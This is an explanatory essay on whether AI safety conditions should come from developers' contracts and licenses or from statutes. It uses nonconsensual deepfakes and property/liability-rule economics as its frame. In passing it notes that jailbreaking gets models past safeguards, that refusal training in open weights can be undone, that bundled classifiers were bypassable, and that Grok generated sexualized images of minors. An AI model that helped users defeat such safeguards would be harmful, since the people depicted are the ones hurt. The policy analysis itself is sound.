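# Private contracts or public rules: where safety conditions on AI use should come from

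## What a safety condition on AI use is, and who can impose one

A safety condition on AI use is a limit on how people may use an AI model, intended to prevent harm. Companies that develop models write these limits into their customer agreements. Legislatures write them into law, and government agencies add more detailed rules under powers that legislatures give them. Courts hear cases when someone sues or prosecutes over a breach. These sources overlap a good deal, so a single act can breach a company's terms, a criminal statute and a private person's rights, and a different party has the power to respond to each breach.

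Suppose a man finds a photograph of a woman he has never met, uploads it to an image-generating model and asks for a nude version. The developer's acceptable use policy may prohibit the request, the model may refuse it, a criminal statute may forbid it, and the woman may be able to sue him for damages.

### Four obstacles to one image

An acceptable use policy is a developer's list of the uses it forbids. SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) covers Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company (formerly xAI). It forbids "undressing or nudifying real persons", and users who do so may lose their accounts. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) similarly ban "non-consensual intimate content". The companies, not governments, wrote these lists. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) examined ten leading developers and found that all ten published the uses they prohibited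 and had chosen those uses themselves.

The man may also get a refusal instead of a picture. Developers train models to decline some requests, and they can add filters that check incoming requests or outgoing images.

In England and Wales, making the picture is a crime. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2025) created the offense, which took effect on February 6, 2026. A person commits it by intentionally creating an image that looks like an intimate photograph of another adult, without that adult's consent or a reasonable belief that the adult consents. A companion offense covers asking for such an image, even if nobody makes it. That offense concerns requests to other people, so it seems to fit a man who commissions the picture better than one who types a prompt.

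The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 621* (2025) lets the woman sue anyone who creates such an image and intentionally discloses it, if he knew or should have known that she had not consented. Instead of calculating her loss, she can ask for statutory damages, which the legislature has set at $1,500 to $50,000, or up to $250,000 if he acted with malice. Disclosure means making the image available to the public, so a man who keeps the picture on his own hard drive is not liable under this claim, though he would still have committed the English offense.

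### Contract, license, statute, regulation, tort

A contract is an agreement that its parties can enforce against each other in court. A license is permission, usually with conditions, to do something that a rights holder could otherwise forbid. A statute is a law that a legislature passes. A regulation is a rule that a government agency makes under a power given by statute. A tort is a wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the injured person can sue for compensation.

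Real documents fit these terms only loosely. "License" is the most ambiguous, because people also use it to mean a permit, the official approval someone needs before starting an activity. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2022), an early proposal for putting limits on use into the licenses of AI models, explains in a footnote that "license" there means a legal contract, not a permit.

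An acceptable use policy usually gets its legal force from a contract that refers to it. In TechTarget's *Business vs. provider*, a guide for companies that buy AI services, Stephen Bigelow explains that developers like this arrangement because they can rewrite the policy alone, whereas changing a contract requires both sides to agree.

The European Union calls some of its statutes "regulations." *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), for example, amended the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, to ban AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent. It belongs with the statutes because the EU's two legislative bodies, the European Parliament and the Council, adopted it. The "delegated acts" that the European Commission, the EU's executive, can adopt to fill in the AI Act are closer to regulations in the ordinary sense.

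The California claim mixes two of the categories, because the injured person sues for money, as in a tort, but under a statute. One reason for using a statute is that the older privacy torts, which judges developed with real photographs and real disclosures in mind, have often not covered deepfakes (realistic synthetic images, video or audio of real people), according to a commentary in the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper.

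### Who has agreed to what

A case like this usually involves four parties. The developer trains the model. A business may build a product on it, passing its customers' requests to the developer through an application programming interface (API), which lets one company's software use another's. The user types the request. The person affected is whoever bears the harm, here the woman in the photograph.

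Most of these parties have contracts with one another. Anyone who uses Grok directly accepts SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* and acceptable use policy by using it. Separate enterprise terms cover businesses that build on the model, and those businesses set terms for their own customers, often passing on the developer's restrictions. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies more widely, to anyone who submits inputs to the company's products, including the customers of businesses that have built its model, Claude, into their own products. Those customers may have no contract with Anthropic, though, if they accepted only those businesses' terms.

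| Parties | Is there a contract between them? |
|---|---|
| Developer and a person who uses its own app | Yes: the developer's consumer terms |
| Developer and a business that builds on the model | Yes: the developer's enterprise terms |
| Business and its customers | Yes: the business's own terms |
| Developer and the customers of that business | Depends on what the customers accepted |
| Person affected and any of the others | Usually none that covers the harm |

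The last row holds even if the woman uses the same chatbot. Her agreement with the developer covers her own use of the model and includes no promise about what a stranger does with her picture.

Legislators divide up the parties differently. The AI Act distinguishes "providers", who develop a system or have one developed and put it on the market, from "deployers", who use a system under their own authority. According to the definitions in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Prohibited AI Practices*, an annotated copy of the law, a person who uses AI for a personal, non-professional activity is not a deployer. The EU's ban on making these images with AI covers users only if they are deployers, so someone who makes one for personal purposes appears to fall outside it and has to be dealt with under national criminal law. But the company that supplied the tool may well be a provider and so covered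 by the ban.

### Legal conditions and technical safeguards

The policy, the statute and the right to sue are legal conditions. They determine what a person may do and what can happen to him if he does something else. The fourth obstacle, the refusal, is a technical safeguard. It makes the forbidden act harder to carry out, whether or not the user has read any terms.

Developers publish "model cards", which describe a model and often list uses outside its intended scope. These lists look like legal conditions, but they do not bind anyone, as the academic paper *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) makes clear.

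When the EU's legislators explained their ban, they listed safeguards that developers can apply throughout a model's life. The developer can clean the training data, so that the model sees less of the relevant material, and train the model to refuse. Once people are using the system, the developer can screen prompts, classify and filter the images, look for patterns of abuse, and set up a procedure for acting on complaints. The list also includes "usage restrictions", which are as much legal as technical, so the legislators did not separate legal from technical measures very strictly.

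The distinction between a safety condition and a safeguard still matters because either can fail while the other holds. In January 2026 Grok produced sexualized images of minors in apparent violation of its developer's own policy, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026). The condition was in place, but the safeguard was inadequate. Conversely, a filter can block a lawful picture, such as one that an adult requests of herself. Statutes do not enforce themselves any more than contracts do. The EU's ban on AI "nudification" began to apply on December 2, 2026, and the next day nine of the ten most popular "nudification" sites were still reachable in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is very little time for an authority to act, so the figure is weak evidence of how well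 the ban will eventually work, but it does show that passing a law does not by itself take a website offline.

Each kind can also support the other. SpaceXSI forbids "jailbreaking", which means writing inputs that get a model past its safeguards, so a user who defeats the refusal breaks the contract whatever image results. Legislators have gone further and attached legal consequences to missing safeguards. The EU rule bars providers from supplying a system intended for making non-consensual intimate images. It also bars them from supplying a general system if such images are a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, a user can get them without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. A clause in the terms of service would not be enough. Similarly, under California law, the operator of a service whose main purpose is making sexual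 deepfakes cannot defend itself by pointing to a statement that users may not depict people without their consent.

### Access through servers and open weights

The value of a safeguard depends on where the model runs. Most commercial chatbots run on computers that the developer controls or rents, and users send requests and receive results over the internet. The developer can therefore add new filters later and cut off a user's access. OpenAI reserves the right to withhold access if it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect its service, its users or anyone else.

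An open-weight model is one whose weights, the numbers it learned in training, anyone can download and run. After the download, the developer cannot see users' requests and has no accounts to close. It can publish a safer version, but it cannot make anyone use it or recall existing copies. Refusal training changes the weights, so it is included in the download, but anyone who has the weights can undo it with further training. Filters that run alongside the model are even easier to remove. SC Media's *Class-action lawsuit against X.ai’s Grok tool expands with new plaintiffs* (2026) reports that women and girls suing over sexual images made with AI allege that Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 1.0 with classifiers that downstream developers could bypass.

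Some customers reach a developer's model through a cloud provider or reseller, which gives the developer less direct contact with the people using it. This is presumably one reason OpenAI requires other companies to get its approval before offering third parties direct access to its models.

Developers who release a model openly can still set legal conditions on its use, because a license can go wherever the weights go. Contractor and colleagues wrote their proposal for developers who wanted to share their work widely and still limit what people did with it. The alternative they considered was OpenAI's approach at the time, which was to release only a much smaller version of its language model GPT-2 at first, and later to offer researchers GPT-3 only through its own servers. But a developer that relies on a license has to find out that somebody has broken it and go to court, and cannot switch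 the model off. EU legislators allowed for this difference. When people get around a system's safeguards, the provider has to take corrective measures that are reasonable for that system, taking into account how it was released, including whether it was released as open source.

### Setting, waiving and enforcing

The developer writes the acceptable use policy and can lift it. OpenAI may grant partners exceptions case by case, and SpaceXSI lets people circumvent its safeguards if they belong to its official "red team" (testers who attack a system to find its weaknesses) or have its written consent. The woman in the photograph has no say in the policy or its exceptions. She can report the picture to the company, but the company decides whether to act. If it does, it usually closes an account, though it can also sue, as xAI sued a Grok user in July 2026 (Moon, 2026, *xAI sues Grok user for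 generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*).

Her position under the statutes is much stronger. In England her consent determines whether the picture is a crime, though the decision to prosecute is not hers alone. In California she can consent by signing a plain-language agreement that describes the material, and she can usually withdraw consent within three business days unless she had at least 72 hours to review the terms first. Either she or a public prosecutor can bring the case, and the prosecutor can seek a civil penalty of $25,000 per violation without proving that she suffered harm. For sexual images of children, the EU's legislators made no exception for consent and allowed only narrow exceptions for work such as criminal investigation and safety testing.

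Much of the economics of the subject depends on these differences over waiver, in particular whether others need a right-holder's consent (a property rule) or can go ahead without it and pay a price set by a court or legislature (a liability rule). The woman's case is unusually clear, since few people would give anyone but her the power of waiver. It is much less obvious who should hold that power over other uses of AI, such as military ones, or whether anyone should. For each use and each risk, the question is who should set the condition, who may waive it, and who may enforce it.

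## Property rules, liability rules and outright bans

In law and economics, the usual starting point for questions about who may waive a limit is *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972), an article on land, pollution and theft. It splits the problem into two decisions. The first is whose interest prevails when two people's interests conflict, as when a factory owner wants to burn cheap coal and his neighbor wants clean air. Whatever the law gives the winner is called an entitlement. The law cannot stay neutral, because if it does nothing about the smoke, it has in effect entitled the factory owner to pollute, since the police will stop the neighbor from putting out the furnace by force.

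The law then has to decide how to protect the entitlement. Under a property rule, the holder can refuse to sell and can set her own price. Under a liability rule, others can take the entitlement without her consent if they pay what a court awards, even if she would have asked for more. Under an inalienability rule, she cannot sell it even to a willing buyer. All three rules can apply to the same house, since a private buyer needs the owner's consent, the government can take the house without consent if it pays compensation, and a sale the owner makes while drunk may be invalid.

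Calabresi and Melamed gave three kinds of reason for deciding which side the law should favor: efficiency, the distribution of wealth, and a leftover category they called "other justice reasons". On efficiency grounds, the cost of a harm should usually fall on whoever can avoid it at the lowest cost. This is easy to apply when a man uses AI to make a nude image of a woman he doesn't know. He can avoid the harm by not asking for the image, while she could avoid it only by keeping every photograph of herself out of his reach. It is harder to apply when a hospital relies on a model for something the model does badly, because either the hospital or the developer might have prevented the harm at low cost.

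### Five rules for one use

Legal writers before 1972 generally recognized three ways to settle a pollution dispute. Calabresi and Melamed noticed that their scheme implied a fourth, in which a neighbor can stop a factory's smoke but has to compensate the factory. Adding inalienability makes five possible rules, each with a counterpart for AI.

| Rule | Pollution | Use of an AI model |
|---|---|---|
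| Property rule for the side that bears the cost | The factory needs the neighbor's consent | The developer may refuse the use, or the person affected may refuse it |
| Liability rule for the side that bears the cost | The factory may pollute and pay damages | The user may proceed and pay a price that a court or legislature sets |
| Property rule for the side that causes the cost | The neighbor can stop the smoke only by paying the factory's price | The person affected must pay the user to stop, at the user's price |
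| Liability rule for the side that causes the cost | The neighbor can stop the smoke by paying a price that a court sets | The person affected must pay to stop the use, at a price that a court sets |
| Inalienability rule | Nobody may pollute beyond a limit, whatever the neighbor agrees to | Nobody may permit the use |

The developer and the person affected share the first row because a single use of AI can involve two conflicts. One is between the developer and the user over what the user can do with the model, and the other is between the user and the person affected over what the user can do to that person. The law can choose a different rule for each. For example, it could let users demand access to a model at a fixed price and still let a woman veto nude images of herself.

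If the law gives her no claim, she can only ask the man to stop or offer him money, though making the person affected pay sounds perverse in her case. Courts have also, in rare cases, let the person affected stop an activity by paying a price the court sets. *Property Rules v. Liability Rules* (Krauss, 1998) explains the idea with *Spur Industries v. Del E. Webb*, a 1972 Arizona case in which a company building homes near a cattle feedlot could have the feedlot shut down but had to compensate its owner. This rule might suit a government that wants a company to withdraw a lawful AI product after spending a lot of money on it.

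### A use worth 100

Suppose a customer wants to use a model in a way that is worth 100 to him, and allowing it costs the developer either 60 or 140. The cost might include staff time, damage to its reputation and the risk of lawsuits. Only the developer knows which figure is correct.

Under a property rule, the customer must get the developer's agreement. If the cost is 60, any price between 60 and 100 leaves both better off, so they should reach a deal and gain 40 between them. If the cost is 140, the customer cannot offer enough and the use does not happen.

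Suppose a statute lets the customer go ahead for a fixed price of 80. He will do so in both cases, because he pays 80 for something worth 100.

| Developer's cost | Property rule | Liability rule with a price of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | Deal; joint gain of 40 | Use goes ahead; customer gains 20, developer gains 20; joint gain of 40 |
| 140 | No deal; no gain or loss | Use goes ahead; customer gains 20, developer loses 60; joint loss of 40 |

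The fixed price goes wrong because the customer's decision no longer depends on what the use costs the developer. If a court knew the true cost and charged it, the results would be the same as under the property rule, without any bargaining, because the customer would pay 60 but not 140.

The joint loss of 40 also assumes that the two sides do not bargain after the statute sets the price. A developer whose cost is 140 would lose 60 if the use went ahead, while the customer would gain only 20, so the developer could pay him between 20 and 60 not to go ahead. This is an instance of Ronald Coase's argument that people who can bargain freely will reach the efficient result whatever the legal rule. The rule still matters to the developer, because under the statute it has to pay to prevent a use that it could have refused for free under the property rule.

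The property rule can also fail, because the developer may demand too much. If its cost is 60 but it demands 110, there is no deal and the gain of 40 is lost. If bargaining fails like this every time, the property rule produces nothing whether the developer's cost is 60 or 140, while the fixed price produces a gain of 40 in the first case and a loss of 40 in the second. The fixed price is then better only if the developer's cost is 60 more often than it is 140.

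### When bargaining is expensive

This is the simplest version of the standard argument for liability rules, which has four premises:

1. A use should go ahead if it is worth more to the user than it costs the holder of the entitlement, and otherwise should not.
2. Under a property rule, it goes ahead only if the two sides make a deal.
3. When bargaining is expensive, many worthwhile deals fail.
4. A court or legislature can set a price that lets most worthwhile uses through and stops most of the others, at less cost than bargaining.

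A liability rule therefore does better when bargaining is expensive. Hardly anyone disputes that a property rule allows the use only if the parties reach a deal, so whether the argument succeeds depends on the other three premises.

The premise about worthwhile uses is an efficiency test, and Calabresi and Melamed did not think efficiency was the only consideration. A rule that passes this test can still make poor people poorer. The test also covers only what people gain and lose, so an objection to the act itself counts only as a loss to those who object.

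Their example of a failed deal is a tract of land called Guidacres, which 1,000 people own in equal parcels. Each owner values their parcel at $8,000, so together they value the tract at $8 million. The 100,000 citizens of a nearby town would pay an average of $100 each, or $10 million, to have a park there. Everyone could gain, but if enough owners hold out for a share of the extra $2 million, the total price rises above $10 million and the town gets no park. Some citizens may also understate what they would pay, hoping that others will cover the cost. Accidents are an even clearer case, since a driver cannot negotiate with every pedestrian he might hit.

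Calabresi and Melamed argued that expensive bargaining favors a liability rule only when it is unclear who can avoid the harm at the lowest cost, a condition people often leave out when they repeat the argument. If that is clear, the law can give the entitlement to the right side, and nobody needs to bargain or set a price. They also explained why the law treats a thief differently from a driver. The thief knows what he is going to take and from whom, so he could have made an offer. If he only had to pay the value of what he took, he could turn any property rule into a liability rule whenever he liked, and criminal punishment is there to prevent that. On this reasoning, the man with the photograph is much closer to the thief than to the driver, because he has chosen the woman and the act. The difficulty of reaching her is no reason to let him go ahead and pay.

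Most of the later debate concerns whether courts can set a good enough price for harm. Courts often misjudge harm, but Kaplow and Shavell (1996), in *Property Rules Versus Liability Rules*, showed that for some important harms these errors do not defeat liability rules. The person who causes the harm usually knows what the activity is worth to him, and a liability rule makes use of that knowledge.

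Suppose, as an illustration, that a type of AI use harms someone by either 60 or 140, equally often, and the court cannot tell which, so it always awards the average, 100. Half of the users gain 30 from the use and half gain 170, and nobody can bargain beforehand. If the law forbids the use, the total surplus is zero. If the law allows it freely, the total is also zero, because the average gain and the average harm are both 100. Under the liability rule, only the users who gain 170 go ahead, which is the right outcome even though the court awards the wrong amount in every case. Each use that goes ahead produces an average surplus of 70, or 35 per potential user.

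This depends on the awards being right on average. Suppose that only one victim in five identifies the person who harmed her and collects the award of 100. A user then expects to pay 20, so even those who gain 30 go ahead, and the result is the same as if the law allowed everyone to. Victims of anonymous online abuse often cannot identify the person responsible, which seriously limits what damages can do for them.

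The cost of setting the price also matters. According to Hylton's *Property Rules and Liability Rules, Once Again* (2005), Krier and Schwab argued in *Property Rules and Liability Rules* (1995) that working out damages is likely to cost more than bargaining, which would favor property rules.

Hylton himself pointed to a case in which the liability rule has no advantage. If an act always harms the victim more than it benefits the person who wants to do it, correctly set damages deter everyone, and so does a prohibition. He argued that the prohibition is then better because people don't have to estimate damages before deciding what to do, the police and criminal courts already exist, and some injuries are very hard to value in money. This is probably the best economic argument for making sexual deepfakes a crime. It requires judging that such an image never benefits its maker more than it harms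 the woman depicted, and most legislatures seem willing to make that judgment.

### Whether a fixed price helps people bargain

A companion to the standard argument is that property rules are better when bargaining is easy, because they force people to negotiate. Ayres and Talley challenged this in *Solomonic Bargaining* (1995). They considered two people who can talk to each other but do not know how much the other values the thing in dispute. The seller tends to exaggerate its value to him and the buyer tends to understate it, so some good deals fail.

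A liability rule, they argued, gives the other side a call option, which is a right to buy at a set price. This changes what the owner bargains about. Suppose the set price is 50, the owner values the thing at 90, and the other person values it at 60. Without a deal, he takes it and pays her 50, so he gains 10 and she has 50 in place of something worth 90 to her. If she pays him 15 to leave it alone, she ends up with 75 and he gains 15, so both do better. An owner who values the thing at only 10 might instead sell it for 25 to someone who values it at 30 and would never pay 50.

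So whether the owner offers to pay or to sell partly reveals how much she values the thing. She would pay to keep it only if she values it above 50, and would sell it for less than 50 only if she values it below 50. In the AI model example, a developer that offered the customer money to stay away would reveal that its cost was above 80. Under a property rule the developer can only sell, so the customer learns much less from its demands.

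In their reply, *Do liability rules facilitate bargaining?*, Kaplow and Shavell agreed that liability rules can do better when people bargain with private information, but they attributed this to a head start, since liability rules can produce more welfare even without bargaining. Suppose total welfare without bargaining is 90 under a liability rule and 70 under a property rule, and perfect bargaining would bring both to 100. If bargaining achieves half of the potential gains, the liability rule reaches 95 and the property rule 85. Bargaining adds more under the property rule, but the liability rule stays ahead. They called this a guess. In their rejoinder, *Distinguishing between consensual and nonconsensual advantages of liability rules*, Ayres and Talley conceded that their original example had not separated the head start from the help with bargaining, and said they claimed only that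 liability rules might help people trade.

Both sides rejected the simple rule that a veto is always better when bargaining is easy, and for AI policy that matters more than which side was right about the cause. One reason to be careful about applying their result is that, as Ayres and Talley noted, the owner's offer may stop being a reliable signal if the other person's valuation depends on what he thinks the owner's valuation is. That seems likely with AI. If a developer offers a hospital money not to use its model for diagnosis, the hospital will wonder whether the developer knows that the model diagnoses badly, and may change its mind about what the use is worth.

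The other reason comes from Kaplow and Shavell, who found that liability rules suit harmful side effects such as pollution and car accidents, while property rules suit the taking of possessions. Part of their explanation, as Hylton reports it, is that if people could take things and pay for them, the owners would retaliate by taking things back. Hylton adds that an owner who values her bicycle at $85 gets only its $75 market price if someone takes it, and that people who know this can happen spend money guarding their possessions and invest less in them. A customer who insists on using a developer's model against its will looks more like someone taking a possession than like a polluter, so on this division the developer should normally have a veto. A bystander injured by an AI system's mistake looks more like the victim of a car accident.

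### Bans that consent cannot lift

People use "ban" for two different kinds of rule. The English offense of creating intimate images is a property rule backed by criminal punishment, because consent removes the crime. The EU's ban on AI systems that make sexual images of children is an inalienability rule, because consent makes no difference. Inalienability rules need further justification because they block transactions that both sides want.

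Calabresi and Melamed gave several reasons for banning a sale outright. One is harm to people outside the deal. If a landowner sells to a polluter, the neighbors suffer, and there may be too many of them to get together and pay him not to sell. The state could charge the buyer a tax equal to the harm. But if the harm is clearly so large that nobody would pay the tax, it is cheaper to forbid the sale than to work out the amount. The same reasoning would support banning an AI service that helps people make biological weapons, however much a customer would pay and whatever the developer thought of the risk.

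Another justification for a ban is that nobody can put an acceptable figure on the harm. Many people would be distressed if someone sold himself into slavery, even if he were happy with the price. Calabresi and Melamed called such harms "moralisms". A state cannot measure them, so it has to ignore them or forbid the sale. Calabresi and Melamed extended a similar argument to pollution that would leave future generations with damage they could not reverse.

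Other reasons for a ban concern the person who wants to agree. People may support a law that stops them from giving in to temptation later, as Ulysses had himself tied to the mast. Others may think they know what is good for someone better than he does himself. Calabresi and Melamed admitted that this reason departs from the usual assumption that individuals are the best judges of their own interests. The law can also stop people from giving up a right to sue. A lawn mower maker might offer a discount to buyers who promise not to sue over injuries, and the law often refuses to enforce such promises. It could treat similar terms from an AI company the same way.

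They warned that a ban may have an unstated motive. Zoning that preserves open space may be good for the poor, but it also raises the price of suburban housing, which benefits existing homeowners. Similarly, a ban on releasing powerful open-weight models might prevent some misuse, but it would also remove competitors of the companies that sell access to closed models. That is a reason to look at who gains from the ban, though it does not show that the ban is wrong.

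The holder of an inalienable right may not sell it but can sometimes get compensation for its loss. A person whose kidney is destroyed by a careless driver, for example, can get compensation despite being forbidden to sell it. Similarly, a legislature could ban a use of AI outright and still let victims sue for damages when someone breaks the law. It can also repeal the ban. Calabresi and Melamed observed that an inalienable right resembles an entitlement that belongs to the public as a whole, which the public can give up only by changing the law.

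### Developers that refuse on principle

The 100/60/140 example assumes that the developer's refusal has a price, but some refusals do not. Two developers might turn down 100 for the same use. One would lose only 60 by allowing it and is waiting for a better offer. The other thinks the use is wrong and would turn down a million. A property rule protects both refusals and a liability rule with a price of 80 overrides both, so neither rule distinguishes bargaining from moral objection.

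Calabresi and Melamed saw part of this problem. If a landowner says his land is worth $12,000 to him when his neighbors sold identical plots for $10,000, a court cannot easily tell whether he is bluffing or attached to the place. But even the sentimental owner in their example would sell at a high enough price. Putting a price on a principled developer's refusal does not work well. If the court treats the developer's loss as infinite, no benefit to anyone could outweigh the refusal, and if it chooses an ordinary number, it has invented that number.

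The difference affects how much harm a mistake can do. Calabresi and Melamed pointed out in a footnote about land that if an owner recently offered to sell for $500,000 more than the buyer is offering, forcing a sale at a price in between cannot hurt him by more than $500,000. The greedy developer's earlier offers set a similar limit, but the principled developer has made no offer, so a court has no such limit.

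An inalienability rule does not fit here either, even though the values involved have no price. It would stop every developer from permitting the use, including those that see nothing wrong with it, and it would stop the objecting developer from changing its mind. That developer wants a veto of its own, which a property rule provides. The usual economic reason for a veto is that bargaining reveals prices, but this does not help when there is no price to reveal. A reason that fits better, according to an encyclopedia entry on government takings published by FindLaw, is that property rules let people refuse transactions that do not make them better off.

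Whether a company's principles deserve this much protection is a separate question, particularly when few other companies could supply the same model. Courts and legislatures can at least look for evidence of sincerity. A refusal is more credible if the developer announced it before the customer came along, applies it to everyone and keeps to it when offered more money. An exception does not by itself show insincerity, since the developer may have made it because the customer had better safeguards, but it looks much worse if the customer simply paid more.

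### Breach of contract and injury to a stranger

When someone breaks a contract, courts in the United States and England usually award expectation damages, the sum that puts the other side where it would have been if he had kept his promise. Much less often, they order specific performance, which requires him to carry out the promise itself. Ayres and Talley class expectation damages as a liability rule and specific performance as a property rule. Even when both lead to damages, a developer's license terms and a deepfake victim's rights have different kinds of protection, because the developer agreed to the arrangement that led to the damages and the victim did not.

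Before signing, a developer can refuse the customer, charge more for a risky use or write into the contract what the customer must pay for a breach. The remedy is therefore part of the bargain. Schwartz and Markovits (2019), in *Who Owns What?*, argue that the right remedy depends on whether the buyer bought the promised thing or only its value. If she bought only the value, a seller who fails to deliver but pays the full value has given her what she was owed and taken nothing from her against her will. The legal scholar Robert Merges has described how owners can also agree among themselves to replace their vetoes with fixed prices. That too differs from a court imposing a price on someone who never agreed to one.

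The two kinds of damages also measure different losses. If a man breaks a developer's terms by making a nude image of a woman he does not know, contract damages compensate the developer for its own losses from the breach. Those might be very small, or they might include the expense of handling complaints and the loss of customers. Contract damages do not measure the harm to the woman, and she does not receive them. Her own claim, under a statute like California's, starts from that harm or from a sum set by the legislature.

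Her claim may not work as a liability rule, either. As Ayres and Talley explain, a fixed award works like a property rule if it is higher than anything the other side could gain, because then nobody has a reason to take and pay. California's statutory damages probably deter a private individual who expects to get caught. A website that makes more money from such images than it expects to pay out could treat the damages as a business expense, unless a court can also order it to stop.

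## Private license terms: whom they bind and how they are enforced

A developer's right to refuse a use has little effect unless the developer can enforce the refusal, and most developers try to do that by contract. How well this works depends on who has agreed to the terms and on what the developer can do to someone who breaks them.

### What the terms contain

A use restriction begins with a clause that names the forbidden use. The 2022 license for Stable Diffusion, an image-generating model that anyone can download, forbids using it to give medical advice or interpret medical results, among other things. Another clause requires anyone who passes on the model, or a modified version of it, to include the same restrictions in their own agreement with the next user. The restrictions therefore reach later users through a chain of contracts, and if one person leaves them out, the next user has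 not agreed to follow them.

Companies that keep their models on their own servers rely on similar chains of contracts when other businesses build on those models. Three teenagers allege that xAI's model powered an app that someone used to make sexual images of them (Huo 2026, *Tennessee teens sue Elon Musk's xAI over AI-generated child sexual abuse material*). xAI's terms would bind a company that built such an app, but the app's user may have no agreement with xAI.

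Developers have five main remedies when someone breaks the terms.

| Remedy | What it does | Does the developer need a court? |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension | Cuts off the user's access for a time | No |
| Termination | Ends the agreement and closes the account | No |
| Damages | Makes the user pay for the developer's own losses | Yes |
| Injunction | Orders the user to stop, on pain of punishment for contempt of court | Yes |
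| Indemnity | Makes the user pay for claims that other people bring against the developer | Yes, if the user will not pay |

### The 2020 proposal for behavioral-use licenses

Software companies were limiting what customers could do long before AI misuse became a concern. Their licenses often allow only internal use, or use only in certain countries. In 2020 Contractor and colleagues proposed that AI developers use licenses to set ethical limits too. Such a behavioral-use license lets people use and share a model except in the ways it lists.

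The proposal responded to a wave of AI ethics guidelines that nobody could enforce. Its supporters also did not want to wait for legislation, because they thought governments act slowly on technology. They noted that the U.S. Federal Trade Commission sued Facebook in December 2020 partly over companies it had bought in 2012 and 2014. A developer could write a license at once, based on its own view of how people might misuse its model.

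Contractor and colleagues acknowledged that violations are hard to detect, and they expected the owner to sue over them for breach of contract or infringement of intellectual property. They also assumed that the licensor has exclusive legal rights over what it licenses. That is a safe assumption for ordinary software, because copyright protects code. Many developers of open-weight models have since adopted such licenses, but it is much less clear that the assumption holds for their models.

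### Henderson and Lemley's argument

Henderson and Lemley (2024) argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that many AI terms of use may have little legal force under U.S. law. Their argument starts with what developers own.

AI developers probably do not own what their models produce. U.S. copyright requires a human author, and 2023 guidance from the Copyright Office makes it unlikely that a developer counts as the author of a picture its model generated. Developers mostly do not claim authorship. OpenAI's terms, for example, transfer to the user whatever rights the company has in the output, "if any". A developer does not need to own a picture to object when a user breaks a safety condition such as a ban on undressing strangers, because the condition concerns what the user does with the model. Once the picture is circulating, a copyright owner could demand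 that websites take it down, but the developer is probably not the owner.

Developers may not own copyright in the weights either. An automated process produces them, and they may be purely functional, like the settings of a machine, which copyright does not protect. A developer could argue that the weights are a database of its training data, but most developers took that data from other people. It could also argue that the weights contain memorized copies of protected works, but developers try to prevent memorization and tend to deny in court that it is typical. The case against copyright is persuasive, though Henderson and Lemley say only that weights are "likely" uncopyrightable, and a court could find authorship in the many choices people make when they train a model. A company that keeps its weights on its own servers can do without copyright, since it can protect them as a trade secret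 and its customers never receive a copy. The problem falls mainly on open-weight developers, who lose trade secret protection when they publish their weights.

Open-source licenses get much of their force from copyright. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a U.S. appeals court held that the terms of one such license were conditions of the permission to copy, so a person who ignored them could be infringing copyright as well as breaking a promise. If copyright doesn't cover a model's weights, someone who downloads them from a third party's website needs no permission to copy them, and ignoring the license terms doesn't infringe copyright.

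But copyright might not help a safety condition much even if it did protect the weights. Courts distinguish between conditions, which they enforce through copyright, and covenants, which are ordinary promises. In *MDY Industries v. Blizzard* (2010), another appeals court required a link between the broken term and one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights, such as copying. A ban on medical advice seems to lack such a link. The developer would probably have to rely on contract law anyway, so Henderson and Lemley's conclusion about use restrictions may hold even if a court disagrees with them about weights.

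Contract law may not always be available to enforce license terms. In the United States, contracts are governed by state law, and the federal Copyright Act preempts, or displaces, state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright. Some courts therefore refuse to enforce contracts that forbid copying material that copyright leaves free to copy, while others enforce them. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a federal appeals court allowed a company selling telephone listings on CD-ROM to enforce a ban on commercial use, even though the court assumed that copyright did not protect the listings. It reasoned that a contract, unlike copyright, binds only the people who made it.

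How much preemption threatens a term depends on what the term forbids. Many developers forbid customers to train competing models on the outputs of their models. Henderson and Lemley expect such terms to do worst in court because they restrict copying and may also violate competition law. A ban on making sexual images of real people does not restrict copying in any ordinary sense. A customer of a hosted model is also paying for access to a service, and the law treats access to information differently from copying it. Preemption therefore seems a weak defense for someone who used a hosted model to make deepfakes, but it would be a stronger one for someone who downloaded open weights, because he received the information itself.

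A license contract does not follow the model's output. If a man makes a deepfake and posts it, the strangers who copy and repost it have agreed to nothing, and the developer cannot change that by redrafting the license. *ProCD* upheld a contract because it bound only its parties, which also means that such a contract cannot be enforced against anyone else. A statute such as California's can reach people who disclose an image whether or not they used the model.

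Henderson and Lemley conclude that legislatures should decide which uses of AI are bad and restrict them by statute. Their reasons concern both effectiveness and who ought to make rules. They think courts have been too quick to enforce whatever a company posts on its website. Their example is Midjourney, an image-generation company whose terms once threatened to "come find" users who infringed copyright and cost it money. Midjourney dropped the threat after researchers studying whether image models reproduce protected works complained about its effect on them.

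Their case for statutes is convincing where the harm falls on strangers. But it does not show that developers should lose the power to turn customers away, which they can exercise without owning any copyright. It also does not answer Contractor and colleagues' objection about delay. California's 2025 statute and England's 2026 offense on sexual deepfakes came years after people began modifying open image models to make them.

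### Whether the user agreed

All of this assumes that the user, at least, has a contract with the developer. In August 2026 a federal judge in California ruled in a user's privacy suit that Grok's sign-up and chat screens did not give reasonably conspicuous notice of its terms, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says*. xAI had tried to enforce a clause in those terms that sends disputes to Texas. The ruling covered only that clause and does not bind other judges, but a user whom xAI sues for breaking its acceptable use policy could likewise argue that the screens did not give adequate notice of the policy.

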